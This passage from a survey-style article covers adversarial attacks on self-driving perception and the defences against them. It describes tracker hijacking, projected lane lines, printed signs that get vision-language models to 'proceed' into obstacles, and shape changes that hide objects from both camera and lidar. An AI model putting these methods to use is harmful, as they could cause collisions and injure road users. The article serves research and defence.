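The memory can't explain all the rooftop results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign had one. That car's detector must have missed the sign throughout the approach, or at least never detected it for long enough for the car to store it. Differences between the cars' own detectors and the public ones probably explain many of the other failed attacks. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so nobody yet knows whether these four would store a false sign as readily as the measure predicts.

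### Attacking the tracker through the detector

An attack on the detector alone may have to succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to hide an object long enough to affect driving. Ma, Wang and colleagues, in *ControlLoc*, cite this figure from an earlier study of trackers to argue for targeting the tracker. Their attack, presented in October 2025, needs only about three frames because it makes the tracker continue the error.

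The attack exploits the tracker's estimate of how each object moves, in three steps:

1. For a frame or so, a pattern erases the box on the real car and creates a false box of similar shape slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and concludes that the car is moving sideways.
2. For a few more frames, another pattern hides the car completely. With no box to match, the tracker moves the track along in the direction it last estimated.
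3. The attack stops and the detector finds the real car again, but its box is now too far from the track to match. The old track goes on drifting until the tracker deletes it, and the real car has to appear in several consecutive frames before it gets a new one.

Suppose a false box shifts the car's track sideways by 0.3 metres in 0.15 seconds. A simple tracker would calculate a sideways speed of 2 metres per second. If it kept the unmatched track for one second, the car would seem to move 2 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

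The attacker can use this to make a stopped car ahead seem to move out of the lane, and the vehicle behind may then drive into it. The attacker can also make a parked car seem to move into the lane, which may cause the vehicle to brake hard unnecessarily.

The false box is hard to place because it barely changes the estimated speed if it is too close to the real position, and the tracker treats it as a different object if it is too far away. Ma and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps. They first change the pattern until the false box is the only one left around the target, then correct the box's position and shape. Pursuing both aims with one combined loss had failed because progress on one undid progress on the other. They also search for the best place on the car for the pattern, which raised the success rate from 20% with a random place to 85%.

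They first tried the attack on recorded driving clips, with four detectors and four trackers. It succeeded 98.1% of the time on average, meaning that the tracker could no longer match the real car to any existing track. The success rate was lowest against Apollo's tracker, at 96.9%. They used the detectors' weights but needed only a few of the trackers' settings, which is why one pattern worked on several trackers.

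A printed pattern can't change from one frame to the next, so for the physical test the researchers mounted a 32-inch monitor on the back of a car and inserted a few attack frames into an advertising video. They filmed it from a moving vehicle in 72 combinations of angle, light and background, and ran Apollo's detector and tracker on the recordings. The attack succeeded in 79% of cases overall. The rate was 87% under cloud, 77% in sunshine and 73% at night, when the screen caused glare. An earlier tracker attack, which the team rebuilt for comparison, never worked in these conditions.

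Finally, they fed the measured shifts into Apollo in a simulator. The paper's summary reports collisions in 72.5% of runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3%, an average of 84.4%. Its results section gives an average of 77.5%, with 72.1% for attacks that move a car out of the lane and 82.9% for attacks that move one in. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but in both sets of figures most runs ended in a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop. Without the attack, the simulated car behaved normally.

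When the attack hid an obstacle, a slow car often avoided a crash because the false track expired before the car reached the obstacle. Higher speed helped against the attack that makes a car brake for a parked one, because a fast car was more likely to get past before the false track had moved far enough to trigger the brakes.

A tracker that keeps an object through many missed frames protects against hiding attacks like those in the stop-sign studies, but it also keeps a hijacked track for longer. Dropping tracks sooner would help against *ControlLoc* but make simple hiding easier. Ma and colleagues also tested a check for implausible motion that compares an object's movement with that of others in its class. The attack got past it 98.8% of the time because the false track moves as a car might. They suggest handling unmatched tracks more strictly, for example by giving each track a confidence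 score.

The simulated vehicle relied on its camera, and no commercial car was tested. When lidar is the main sensor, it can often correct the error. The attacker also needs a screen on a vehicle they control, so the attack suits a deliberate crash or insurance fraud better than vandalism.

### Small cars that steer from a single picture

Some systems have no object tracker between the picture and the steering. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, experimented with two small research vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom, which drive at 1 to 2 metres per second. On each, a network predicts the point the road is heading towards from the lower half of the camera picture, and a simple controller turns that point into a steering angle.

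These tests are closed-loop, meaning that each steering command changes the camera's next image. Errors can then build up, as when a car drifts towards the edge of the road, gets an unfamiliar view and steers even worse. Later commands can also correct earlier errors. A test on recorded images can't show either effect.

Each run lasted 13 seconds, with the attack starting after five. In most attacks, the attacker already had access to the vehicle's software and could alter pictures, steering commands or timing. One attack worked from outside by projecting false lane lines onto the road. These changed the steering strongly while the processor's workload stayed normal. An attack that optimised each picture in several steps also changed the steering, but it slowed the vehicle's computer. Flooding the system with traffic or delaying frames mainly made it sluggish.

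A fooled model can therefore change a vehicle's steering when nothing checks its output. But an attacker who can rewrite steering commands has little need for adversarial images, so the projector test is the relevant one for a product with a public vision model. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which patches on the road surface caused automated lane centring to steer out of the lane within a driver's reaction time. Lane markings seem more vulnerable to attack than stop signs because the car has to follow them continuously and can't rely for long on earlier images. Researchers have since tried several defences on Openpilot, which also relies largely on one network.

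### Signs that the model can read

A conventional sign detector has no class for a piece of cardboard marked "proceed". A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, can read the cardboard and may treat the word as an instruction. Developers want these models in vehicles because the models may handle unusual scenes, such as a road worker directing traffic by hand.

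Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, exploited this with printed signs. Their attacker can't see the model's weights but can send it pictures, and knows the instructions that the vehicle gives it. The attacker looks for the wording w and the colours c that maximise

(1/N) Σ 1[ f(p, Iᵢ with sign (w, c)) = y ].

Here f is the model, p the vehicle's instructions, Iᵢ one of N pictures of the scene, and y the command the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 when the model gives that command and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the success rate. The attacker uses many pictures because the sign has to work in one the attacker hasn't seen, which is also why Athalye and colleagues average over views. The search tries a batch of signs, keeps the best, and draws the next batch from similar ones.

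The researchers tested the signs on DriveLM, a research system in which a model receives pictures from six cameras, answers a series of questions about the scene and then outputs an action. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the attack succeeded on 81.8% of the pictures used to design the signs. With InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, it succeeded on 54.7%.

They also built a miniature car that stops for an obstacle, in this case a second small robot. They printed signs telling it to go on and put them either on the obstacle or beside the route. The table gives the share of pictures for which each model gave the command the attacker wanted. The DriveLM rows use new pictures:

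| Test | Model | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Miniature car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Miniature car, sign beside the route | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The results for GPT-4o are strong. Those for InternVL on DriveLM are much weaker, because InternVL gave the dangerous answer to a third of the pictures with no sign in them. The difference probably comes from reading ability, as Burbano and colleagues suggest, because a model that reads signs better is easier to mislead with one. One of GPT-4o's answers included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended it because the sign read "PROCEED ONWARD".

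Much of the effect comes from the words on the sign. In tests where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 66% of the time with GPT-4o, and optimising the colours as well raised this to 84%. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which some passers-by might not understand.

Published weights matter less here than for any other attack on vehicles described so far. GPT-4o was the easier target even though its weights are secret, and the researchers found no significant gain from using a model's weights. A sign in plain words is closer to the sceptics' simple methods than to an adversarial patch, except that it works by getting the model to act on its words instead of by blocking the model's view.

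Still, the miniature car's figures are for wrong commands in response to photographs, not collisions. The researchers ran one closed-loop test, in which a simulated drone had to choose between two rooftops. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the cluttered one in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign reading "Safe to land".

None of these tests used a production car. The models were general-purpose, and training a model for driving might teach it to ignore such signs, although nobody has shown that it does. A production car may also have a separate emergency brake that doesn't depend on the model's answer. A driving model can't simply ignore all text, because drivers have to obey temporary signs at roadworks and accidents.

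Researchers have begun to attack models built specifically for driving. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) covers adversarial patches on driving systems built around vision-language models. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacks models that write out their reasoning before they choose a path, including Alpamayo 1.5, one of Nvidia's open driving models. It corrupts the text these models receive, then runs them in a closed-loop driving simulation.

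In *ReasonBreak*, corrupted text often pushed the simulated vehicle away from its normal path and sometimes made it collide, leave the road or drive in the wrong lane. Alpamayo 1.5 was more resistant than the other models. The harm varied by model and by type of incident, and some attacks prevented a failure because the vehicle was already driving badly and the attack moved it onto a different path. These results are evidence that the models' driving depends on the text they receive. However, an attacker needs some access to the vehicle's software, or to whatever sends it instructions, to alter that text, so the results don't show that a roadside sign could have the same effect.

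### Tests on a track

The simulator studies tested the whole driving system but no real car. The rooftop study used real cars but observed only their displays, and the text-sign study used neither a production car nor normal speeds. Independent track tests could cover the whole driving system of current production cars at normal speeds, with the automatic driving functions switched on and a soft dummy in place of anything the car might hit.

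The testers would need at least three versions of each sign: an ordinary one, one carrying the adversarial pattern, and one carrying a plain sticker of the same size. They should test false signs as well as hidden ones, since the memory in commercial cars ought to make false signs the more effective attack. A moving screen would test the tracker, and a sign in plain words would test any car that uses a vision-language model. Each time the car approached a sign, they would record what the display showed, when the car began to brake and where it stopped.

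If manufacturers gave testers their models under contract, a white-box test would show whether a car resists attacks because its driving system copes with errors, or only because outsiders don't yet have its detector. The 2023 simulator study suggests that the patterns should also account for the car's braking distance, since otherwise a failed attack may reflect the attacker's design more than the car's resistance.

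The number of runs is manageable. If a car behaved correctly in all of 60 independent approaches, the testers could be about 95% confident that the attack works less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car for 42 approaches, so 60 approaches to each of four signs might take about 12 hours per car at a similar pace. Because the light would change over that time, the testers would have to mix the order of the signs to spread the good conditions across all four. They would also have to repeat the tests after major software updates.

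## Can the model itself be made robust, and at what cost?

A tracker that copes with missed detections can let a car stop in time, but the detector is still easy to fool. An integrator could try to make the detector itself robust instead, and a publisher who released a robust version would help every product built on it. Most work on robust models uses adversarial training. Other defences clean the image before the model processes it, or run the model on many partly covered copies of the image.

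### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small even after an attacker has made the most harmful change to each picture that the limit allows:

min over θ of the average of [ max over d of L(x + d, θ, y) ], with |dᵢ| ≤ e.

The inner maximum is a white-box attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. One training step works like this:

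1. The program takes a batch of pictures with their correct labels.
2. It keeps the weights fixed and changes the pictures in several small steps, each of which raises the loss.
3. It keeps the altered pictures fixed and adjusts the weights once to lower the loss on them.

The program has to run a new attack on every batch, because the weights have changed and the old alterations may no longer be the worst ones. Each attack step takes about as much computing as one ordinary training step, so with ten attack steps per batch, training takes about eleven times as long. Variants with a single attack step take roughly twice as long as ordinary training. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

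In the earlier example of a weighted sum, an attack raised the score of a picture without a face from −2 to 0.36, so the model detected a face. A common loss for such a picture is ln(1 + eˢ), where s is the score. The attack raises this loss from 0.13 to 0.89. Ordinary training would hardly adjust the weights, since the loss before the attack is already small, but adversarial training tries to lower the loss after the attack.

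The model can be made more robust by giving up weak cues. Suppose half of the weights together contribute only −0.3 to the original score. Setting them to zero moves that score from −2 to −1.7, but it also halves the attacker's gain to 1.18. The attacked picture now scores −0.52, which gives the right label. However, the model becomes less decisive on ordinary pictures, and it will mislabel some that depended on the weak cues.

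### Robust classifiers

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, maintain a public leaderboard of robust classifiers and a collection of their weights. According to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, the most robust ImageNet model on the leaderboard labels 78.80% of ordinary pictures correctly. It still labels 62.12% correctly after AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods, has changed each pixel value by up to 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for other entries under the same limit, measured on 1,000 pictures. The table combines the two sources:

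| Model and year | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct after AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2, 2020 | 70.5% | 40.0% |
| XCiT-L12, 2022 | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-S, 2023 | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Swin-B, 2024 | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| MeanSparse Swin-L, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The figure of 62.12% may be slightly too high. For a related model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, Bunzel gives a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while Croce and colleagues list 73.10%. Croce and colleagues also accept results from attacks designed for one particular model, which may explain their lower number.

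Even so, the gain over normal training is large. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes a normally trained network that labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones.

The loss of accuracy is also large. Bunzel compared all 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The best ordinary model of any architecture reached 91.0%, 12.2 points above the most robust model. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so neither figure reflects the two years of work since.

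These averages let us redo Raff and colleagues' cost comparison with measured robustness. The robust models average 73.12% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 46.69% under attack, while their ordinary counterparts average about 81.64% on unaltered pictures. If the ordinary models fail on every attacked picture and all errors cost the same, the robust models make fewer errors only when attackers alter more than about 15% of all pictures. If an error caused by an attack costs 100 times as much as any other, the robust models' errors cost less in total once attackers alter more than about 0.2%. A firm that fears a few expensive attacks might therefore accept the loss of accuracy, though a holiday-photo service would have no reason to.

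The 4/255 limit covers only faint changes to an image file, whereas a printed patch can change a pixel from black to white. Training against faint changes doesn't reliably help against bad weather either. Croce and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary CIFAR-10 model labelled 74.4% of pictures correctly in the heaviest simulated fog, while three adversarially trained models labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. They add that adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of damage to the picture, but a model used in a car would still need to be tested in fog.

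### Detectors trained on several attacks

Detectors are harder to train this way, because an attacker can hide an object, change its label or move its box. Winter and colleagues wanted to know which attacks make the best training material. They took YOLOv3, already trained on COCO, and fine-tuned it on pictures altered by the attacks from their benchmark. They then tested each version on eight attack settings. The table gives mAP on ordinary pictures and under two of the hardest attacks, OSFD and a strong version of EBAD:

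| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Ordinary pictures | Strong EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| Strong EBAD | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% strong EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on one attack gives the best result against that attack. Training on the mixture comes within about a point of the best in both columns, and its lowest score in the eight tests is 64.8. Every model trained on a single attack scores 54 or lower in at least one test. The lowest score matters most to an integrator because an attacker can choose the method. The mixture probably works because OSFD disturbs both where the detector finds objects and how it labels them, while EBAD mainly disturbs the labels.

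The loss on ordinary pictures is only 2.8 points. Winter and colleagues tried to avoid it by adding ordinary pictures to the training set, but the tradeoff wasn't worthwhile. When only a quarter of the pictures were adversarial, a detector trained on CAA gained about 2 points on ordinary pictures but fell from 53.0 to 23.0 under OSFD.

This method takes less computation than full adversarial training because the researchers made the altered pictures once instead of generating new ones at every training step. OSFD took 44 seconds per picture on their graphics card, and EBAD took 17. The mixture would therefore take about 52 hours to prepare for the roughly 5,000 training pictures in VOC2007.

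Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures alone raised mAP under a weaker version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the detector becoming better suited to the test pictures. Another possible explanation is that the attack pictures were still aimed at the original weights, which fine-tuning had changed. If so, the results show how well a hardened detector resists an attacker who has only the public model it came from. An attacker with the hardened weights could target them directly and would probably do better.

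An integrator can also start with a robust backbone. Li, Chen and Hu (2025), as summarised by Winter and colleagues, found that a detector became much more robust when its backbone had been trained on adversarial examples beforehand, with no change to the detector's architecture. Integrators can take such backbones from public robust ImageNet classifiers, many of which have architectures that detectors already use as backbones.

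Patches need separate defenses. Winter and colleagues describe Meta Adversarial Training, which trains a detector against patches designed to work on any picture. Another method limits how much the detector relies on an object's surroundings, because a patch beside an object can hide it from the detector without touching it.

### Defences tried on openpilot

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several defences on the openpilot network that estimates the distance to the car ahead. The attacks altered the part of each recorded frame that showed that car. Auto-PGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, was the most effective. When the car was within 20 metres, it made the network overestimate the distance by an average of 34.45 metres, which could delay braking.

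The table gives the average error under this attack. A negative number means that the network places the car too close:

| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Extra time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | none |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | about 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | about 20 ms |
| Training on random noise | 7.43 m | 7.01 m | none |
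| Training on a mix of attacks | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | none |
| Cleaning with a diffusion model | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 1–2 s |

Median blurring replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, can remove the attacker's changes by rebuilding the picture in small steps. The diffusion model gave the lowest error at close range, but a car at 30 miles per hour travels between 13 and 27 metres while it cleans one frame. Random resizing made distant cars seem about 21 metres closer than they were, which could cause needless braking.

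Training on a mix of attacks looks like the best choice here. Chen and colleagues warn that it harms estimates at long range, citing an average error of −43.04 metres from a single test that added random noise to frames showing cars 60 to 80 metres away. Under the three real attacks, the same network's error at that distance was between 0.16 and 1.47 metres. The noise test therefore needs repeating before an integrator gives the warning much weight.

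A more serious reason for caution is that training on plain random noise worked nearly as well as training on attacks, reducing the close-range error from 34.45 to 7.43 metres. Such training normally gives a model little protection against optimised attacks. The likely explanation is that the retrained networks were tested on images made to fool the original network, so any retraining would have helped.

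The stop-sign experiments used YOLOv8 and had mixed results. Training on the mix raised mAP from 72.65 to 88.63 under a one-step gradient attack, but lowered it from 95.09 to 87.90 under Auto-PGD and from 88.97 to 81.95 under RP₂, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. Training only on RP₂ was worse, cutting mAP under the one-step attack to 40.78. Random noise hurt the undefended detector far more than Auto-PGD did, which suggests the optimised attack was not working properly in this test. If so, the results are weak evidence of how the defences would cope with a strong attack on stop signs.

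All of these figures describe the network's output on recorded frames. The researchers did not test whether the car would have braked.

### Encoders, and what happens after fine-tuning

A robust encoder could protect many products at once, just as a vulnerable one exposes them. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder without using any labels. Their objective was

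min over θ of the average of [ max over d of ‖E(x + d) − E₀(x)‖² ],

where E₀ is the original encoder and E the new one with weights θ. The attacker's part of the program pushes the embedding of the altered picture as far as possible from the original embedding, and training pulls it back. On ordinary pictures, the new encoder also stays close to the old one. Integrators can therefore put it into a product built on CLIP without retraining the rest, and the researchers did this with vision-language models.

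Such changes usually make the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, cite an earlier method, Gen-AF, that raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered it on ordinary pictures from 81.99% to 68.69%. Their own defence, ZePAD, is meant to avoid this loss by combining three encoders. The integrator fine-tunes two public encoders on adversarial examples and trains a third on ordinary pictures only. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the system favours the more confident answers. The third encoder is expected to be confident about ordinary pictures, and the other two about altered ones.

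The "zero sacrifice" in the title holds on average but not in every case. With encoders originally trained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD changed accuracy on ordinary pictures as follows:

| Task | Average change over 11 encoders | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.23 points | −3.83 |
| STL10 | −0.12 | −2.94 |
| Animals | +9.62 | +4.16 |
| German traffic signs | +15.34 | +10.03 |
| House numbers | +28.19 | +20.65 |

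In the first two rows, 10 of the 22 results were losses. The big gains come from tasks unlike CIFAR-10, where the public encoder already did poorly. ZePAD's third encoder learns from the new task's pictures, which would probably have raised accuracy without any defence. A fairer comparison would give the undefended system an extra encoder too. ZePAD also runs three encoders for every picture, so it needs roughly three times the computing.

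Whether robustness survives fine-tuning depends on which weights the integrator changes. Suppose the encoder stays frozen and the integrator adds a part that computes a weighted sum of the embedding, with weights w. An attack can then change the score by at most

‖w‖ × ‖E(x + d) − E(x)‖.

If ‖w‖ is 5 and no attack moves the embedding by more than 0.1, the score can't change by more than 0.5. The encoder's robustness carries over to the new part, although large weights can remove most of it. The 0.1 is only an estimate, because adversarial training limits the effect of the attacks found during training and doesn't guarantee anything about others.

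If the integrator fine-tunes the encoder on ordinary pictures, the loss does nothing to keep the embedding steady under attack. Fine-tuning can also restore the weak cues that adversarial training had removed, because they improve accuracy on ordinary pictures. Consistent with this, Winter and colleagues found much less robustness when only a small share of the training pictures were adversarial. Lei and colleagues write that existing defences for encoders need new adversarial training for each task, which ZePAD tries to avoid. An integrator who wants to keep a public model's robustness should therefore freeze the encoder or include attacks in the fine-tuning, and measure robustness again on the finished model.

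### Proofs against patches

Adversarial training is tested against known attacks, so a better attack may succeed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, provides such a proof for patch attacks on image classifiers. It covers parts of the picture with masks large enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the patch is.

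Take a photograph of a stop sign with a patch in the top left corner that makes the classifier answer "speed limit". The defence uses nine mask positions:

1. It makes nine copies, each with one mask. In eight copies the patch is still visible and the answer is "speed limit". In the ninth, the mask covers the patch and the answer is "stop".
2. Because the answers differ, it takes the copy with the minority answer and adds a second mask, trying all nine positions in turn. The patch stays covered, so all nine answers are "stop".
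3. A minority answer that survives every second mask wins, so the output is "stop".

If a mask causes a mistake on an ordinary picture by covering an important part of the sign, the second masks will often produce different answers. The defence then rejects the minority answer and keeps the majority answer.

To certify a picture whose correct label is known, the tester covers the unpatched picture with every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are in the same place. Nine mask positions give 45 combinations. If the classifier is right on all of them, no patch of the permitted size can change the defence's answer. Once one mask covers the patch, the classifier gives the right answer wherever the second mask goes, because the result is one of the combinations already checked. If the first mask misses the patch and the classifier gives a wrong answer, one of the second masks will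 cover the patch and restore the right answer, so the defence rejects the wrong one.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 62.1% were both correct and certified against one square patch covering 2% of the picture. That certified rate can't be compared directly with the similar AutoAttack figure, because the threats are different. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide filled the picture, a 2% patch would be a single sticker about 11 centimetres square. Eykholt and colleagues' attack used several stickers, and the patch that Thys and colleagues held in front of the body was 40 centimetres square.

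The copies make the method slow. With 36 mask positions, the classifier processes each picture at least 36 times, plus another 36 times for each minority answer. If one pass takes 5 milliseconds, the first round takes 180 milliseconds. This would suit a system that checks one photograph at a time, but not a car that processes 30 frames a second.

ObjectSeeker, published in 2023 by Xiang and other colleagues, extends the idea to detectors and hiding attacks. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the picture and makes two masked copies for each line, one with everything on one side covered and one with everything on the other side covered. If a patch is to the left of a pedestrian, one of these copies covers the patch and leaves the pedestrian visible. The detector runs on every copy, and the software adds any new boxes to those from the full picture. An attacker can't remove a box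 that the detector found in a copy where the patch is covered. Winter and colleagues note that the method doesn't need to know what the patch looks like or where it is.

Its developers reported about a 1% loss of performance on ordinary pictures, and certified rates roughly 10 to 40 percentage points above earlier work. However, when the patch is on the object itself, the mask covers part of the object too, so the guaranteed box may surround only the rest. The guarantee also doesn't cover detections of objects that aren't there. With ten lines in each direction, the detector has to run 41 times per frame.

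*Adversarial Background* (Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, 2025) attacked the ObjectSeeker defence with a texture that fills the whole scene instead of a small patch. In simulation, the attack cut a YOLOv5 detector's recall (the share of people it found) by 43 points without a defence, and ObjectSeeker reduced that loss only to 35 points. In a physical test with a 70-inch monitor, the attack prevented detection in 70% of video frames.

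The researchers say that this attack defeats ObjectSeeker. It does in practice, but the certificate is still correct because it applies only to patches that a mask can cover while leaving enough of the object visible. A full-scene texture surrounds the person, so a mask that covers everything to the left leaves the texture above, below and to the right. The certificate therefore gives no protection against this attack. An attacker would need to control most of what the camera sees behind the person, which is difficult on an open street and easier beside a large advertising screen.

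### Why published defences fail

An attack can fail because the model is robust, or only because the defence has made the gradient useless. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, can tell these apart. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence from their leaderboard because they often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness:

- **Defences with zero gradients.** If the software rounds pixel values to a few levels, tiny changes usually have no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. The attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the direction of each step.
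- **Defences with randomness.** If the software resizes each picture at random, one gradient is unreliable. The attacker can average over many random sizes, as Athalye and colleagues averaged over views.
- **Defences with an optimisation loop.** If the software cleans a picture in many steps, calculating a gradient through all of them is hard. The attacker can approximate the loop or use only the model's outputs.

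Chen and colleagues tested all three kinds of defence on openpilot: reducing the number of pixel levels, random resizing, and repeated cleaning with a diffusion model. None of these results shows what would happen if the attacker knew about the defence.

ZePAD relies on the encoder trained on ordinary pictures being less confident about altered ones, but an attacker can optimise for confidence as well as for a wrong answer. Someone who had all three encoders could look for a change that makes one of them confidently wrong and the others unsure. An attacker who has only the public encoders may not manage this, because the integrator trains the third privately, but that protection depends on keeping the third encoder secret.

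Even for properly robust models, measured accuracy depends on the choice of attack. In a demonstration on 50 pictures, Croce and colleagues measured one model's accuracy as 58% under a basic gradient attack and 52% under a reduced-compute version of AutoAttack. For eleven of the ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 6 points more than a gradient attack with 100 steps.

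Many researchers have published defences after testing them against adaptive attacks that were too weak. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the defences' developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Breaking each one took expert work, because the attacker had to understand how the defence operated and design an attack to match.

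AI agents may make that work much easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a defence's paper and code and asks it to produce adversarial examples that beat the defence. The researchers' agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises, but only 13% of those taken from real research code. With a stronger language model, the rates were 54% and 21%. The agents had more trouble getting a usable gradient from research code, which is often badly organised, than from the tidy exercises.

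Those results date from March 2025, and coding agents have improved considerably since then, so the 21% success rate is better treated as a minimum for current agents. An integrator can use the same kind of agent to test a defence before shipping it, but the agent's failure to break the defence is only weak evidence that a skilled person would fail too.

### What an integrator could accept

Winter and colleagues' mixture lowers accuracy by roughly two or three mAP points and adds no running time, which seems acceptable for a detector in a car or a security camera. The integrator would need to confirm that the loss doesn't fall mainly on distant or partly hidden pedestrians, since this may not show in the average. The mixture protects against faint changes to the image, so the integrator also has to train and test against printed patches if those are the real threat.

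Several of the other options are too slow for live video. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Blurring would take about 20 milliseconds, while diffusion cleaning and large numbers of masked copies would take too long on ordinary hardware. A website that checks uploaded pictures can take a second or two, and its operator could use masked copies if the expected attack is one small patch. The operator would have to state the largest patch the guarantee covers and send pictures that fail the check to a person.

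A programmer can load a robust classifier from Croce and colleagues' public collection with one line of code, and Schlarmann and colleagues have published the weights of their robust versions of CLIP. Detectors have no comparable collection with an agreed test, so integrators usually have to start from a robust backbone and do the adversarial training themselves. Robust weights can still contain a backdoor, and they make better surrogates for attacks on other robust models. Anyone who builds on public weights should assume that attackers have them too, and should test the finished model against attacks that use its own weights.

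## What must the builder of the finished system add, and who is answerable?

Even a hardened detector gives wrong answers on some attacked pictures, and the integrator decides how the product handles those errors. The integrator can add a second sensor, a monitor that looks for attacks, a safe fallback, a human reviewer, or a way to replace the model after sale. European law makes the integrator answerable for much of this, but it doesn't specify how rigorously anyone must test a product against attacks before selling it.

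### Checking one sensor against another

A printed patch changes an object's colours but not its shape, so a lidar should still detect a pedestrian whom the patch hides from the camera. Combining data from different sensors is called sensor fusion. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software pairs a lidar box with a camera box if they overlap enough in the picture. In early fusion, the software combines the sensor data first, and one network detects objects in the combined data.

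With late fusion, the integrator has to choose what happens when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attack fools the camera 90% of the time, while the lidar misses 2% of real pedestrians and reports a false one 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the choice has these effects:

| The car reports a pedestrian if | Real pedestrian missed (hiding attack) | False pedestrian reported (appearing attack) |
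|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects one | 1.8% | 90.1% |
| Both sensors detect one | 90.2% | 0.9% |

Neither rule stops both attacks. A compromise would be to slow down when one sensor detects something and brake hard only when both do.

A second sensor helps only if it measures whatever the attacker altered. Lidar can't reliably read a stop sign or tell a red light from a green one, so adding it wouldn't stop sticker attacks on signs. The integrator also pays for the sensor, its calibration and the computing in every vehicle.

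Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged the assumption that at least one sensor will be right. They altered the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, by a few centimetres, because shape affects both the laser returns and the camera image. Their program simulated both sensors to search for a shape that neither detector would find. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining the detectors' outputs could have recovered it.

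In tests on 100 recorded road scenes, models from Apollo and Autoware missed the altered cones and benches in every scene, and the altered toy cars in 91% to 97%. Random dents of about the same average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so most of the attack's success came from the optimisation. In a simulator, an Apollo vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

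The physical evidence is more limited. A lidar on a real car detected an altered cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain cube in 84 of 99, but that test had no camera. To test both sensors, the researchers put a cone less than a sixth of full size on a paper road. The system detected a plain cone at 19 of 20 positions and the altered one at 2 of 20. Nobody drove a car at a full-size cone. The attacker also had the weights of both models.

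Smoothing the sensor data was the best defence Cao and colleagues tried, but the attack still worked 66% of the time. They suggest adding radar, or adding cameras and lidars in different places so that the attacker would have to find a shape that works from several viewpoints. They don't expect radar to solve the problem, since an object's shape affects radar too.

Researchers have rarely studied such combined attacks. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most dealt with one sensor at a time. They also point to a lack of defences that check the sensors against one another. They then simulated a combined attack with an infrared laser and false lidar signals, which made a realistic false object appear in the data from both sensors. They call this threat practical, but a digital simulation is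 weak evidence for that.

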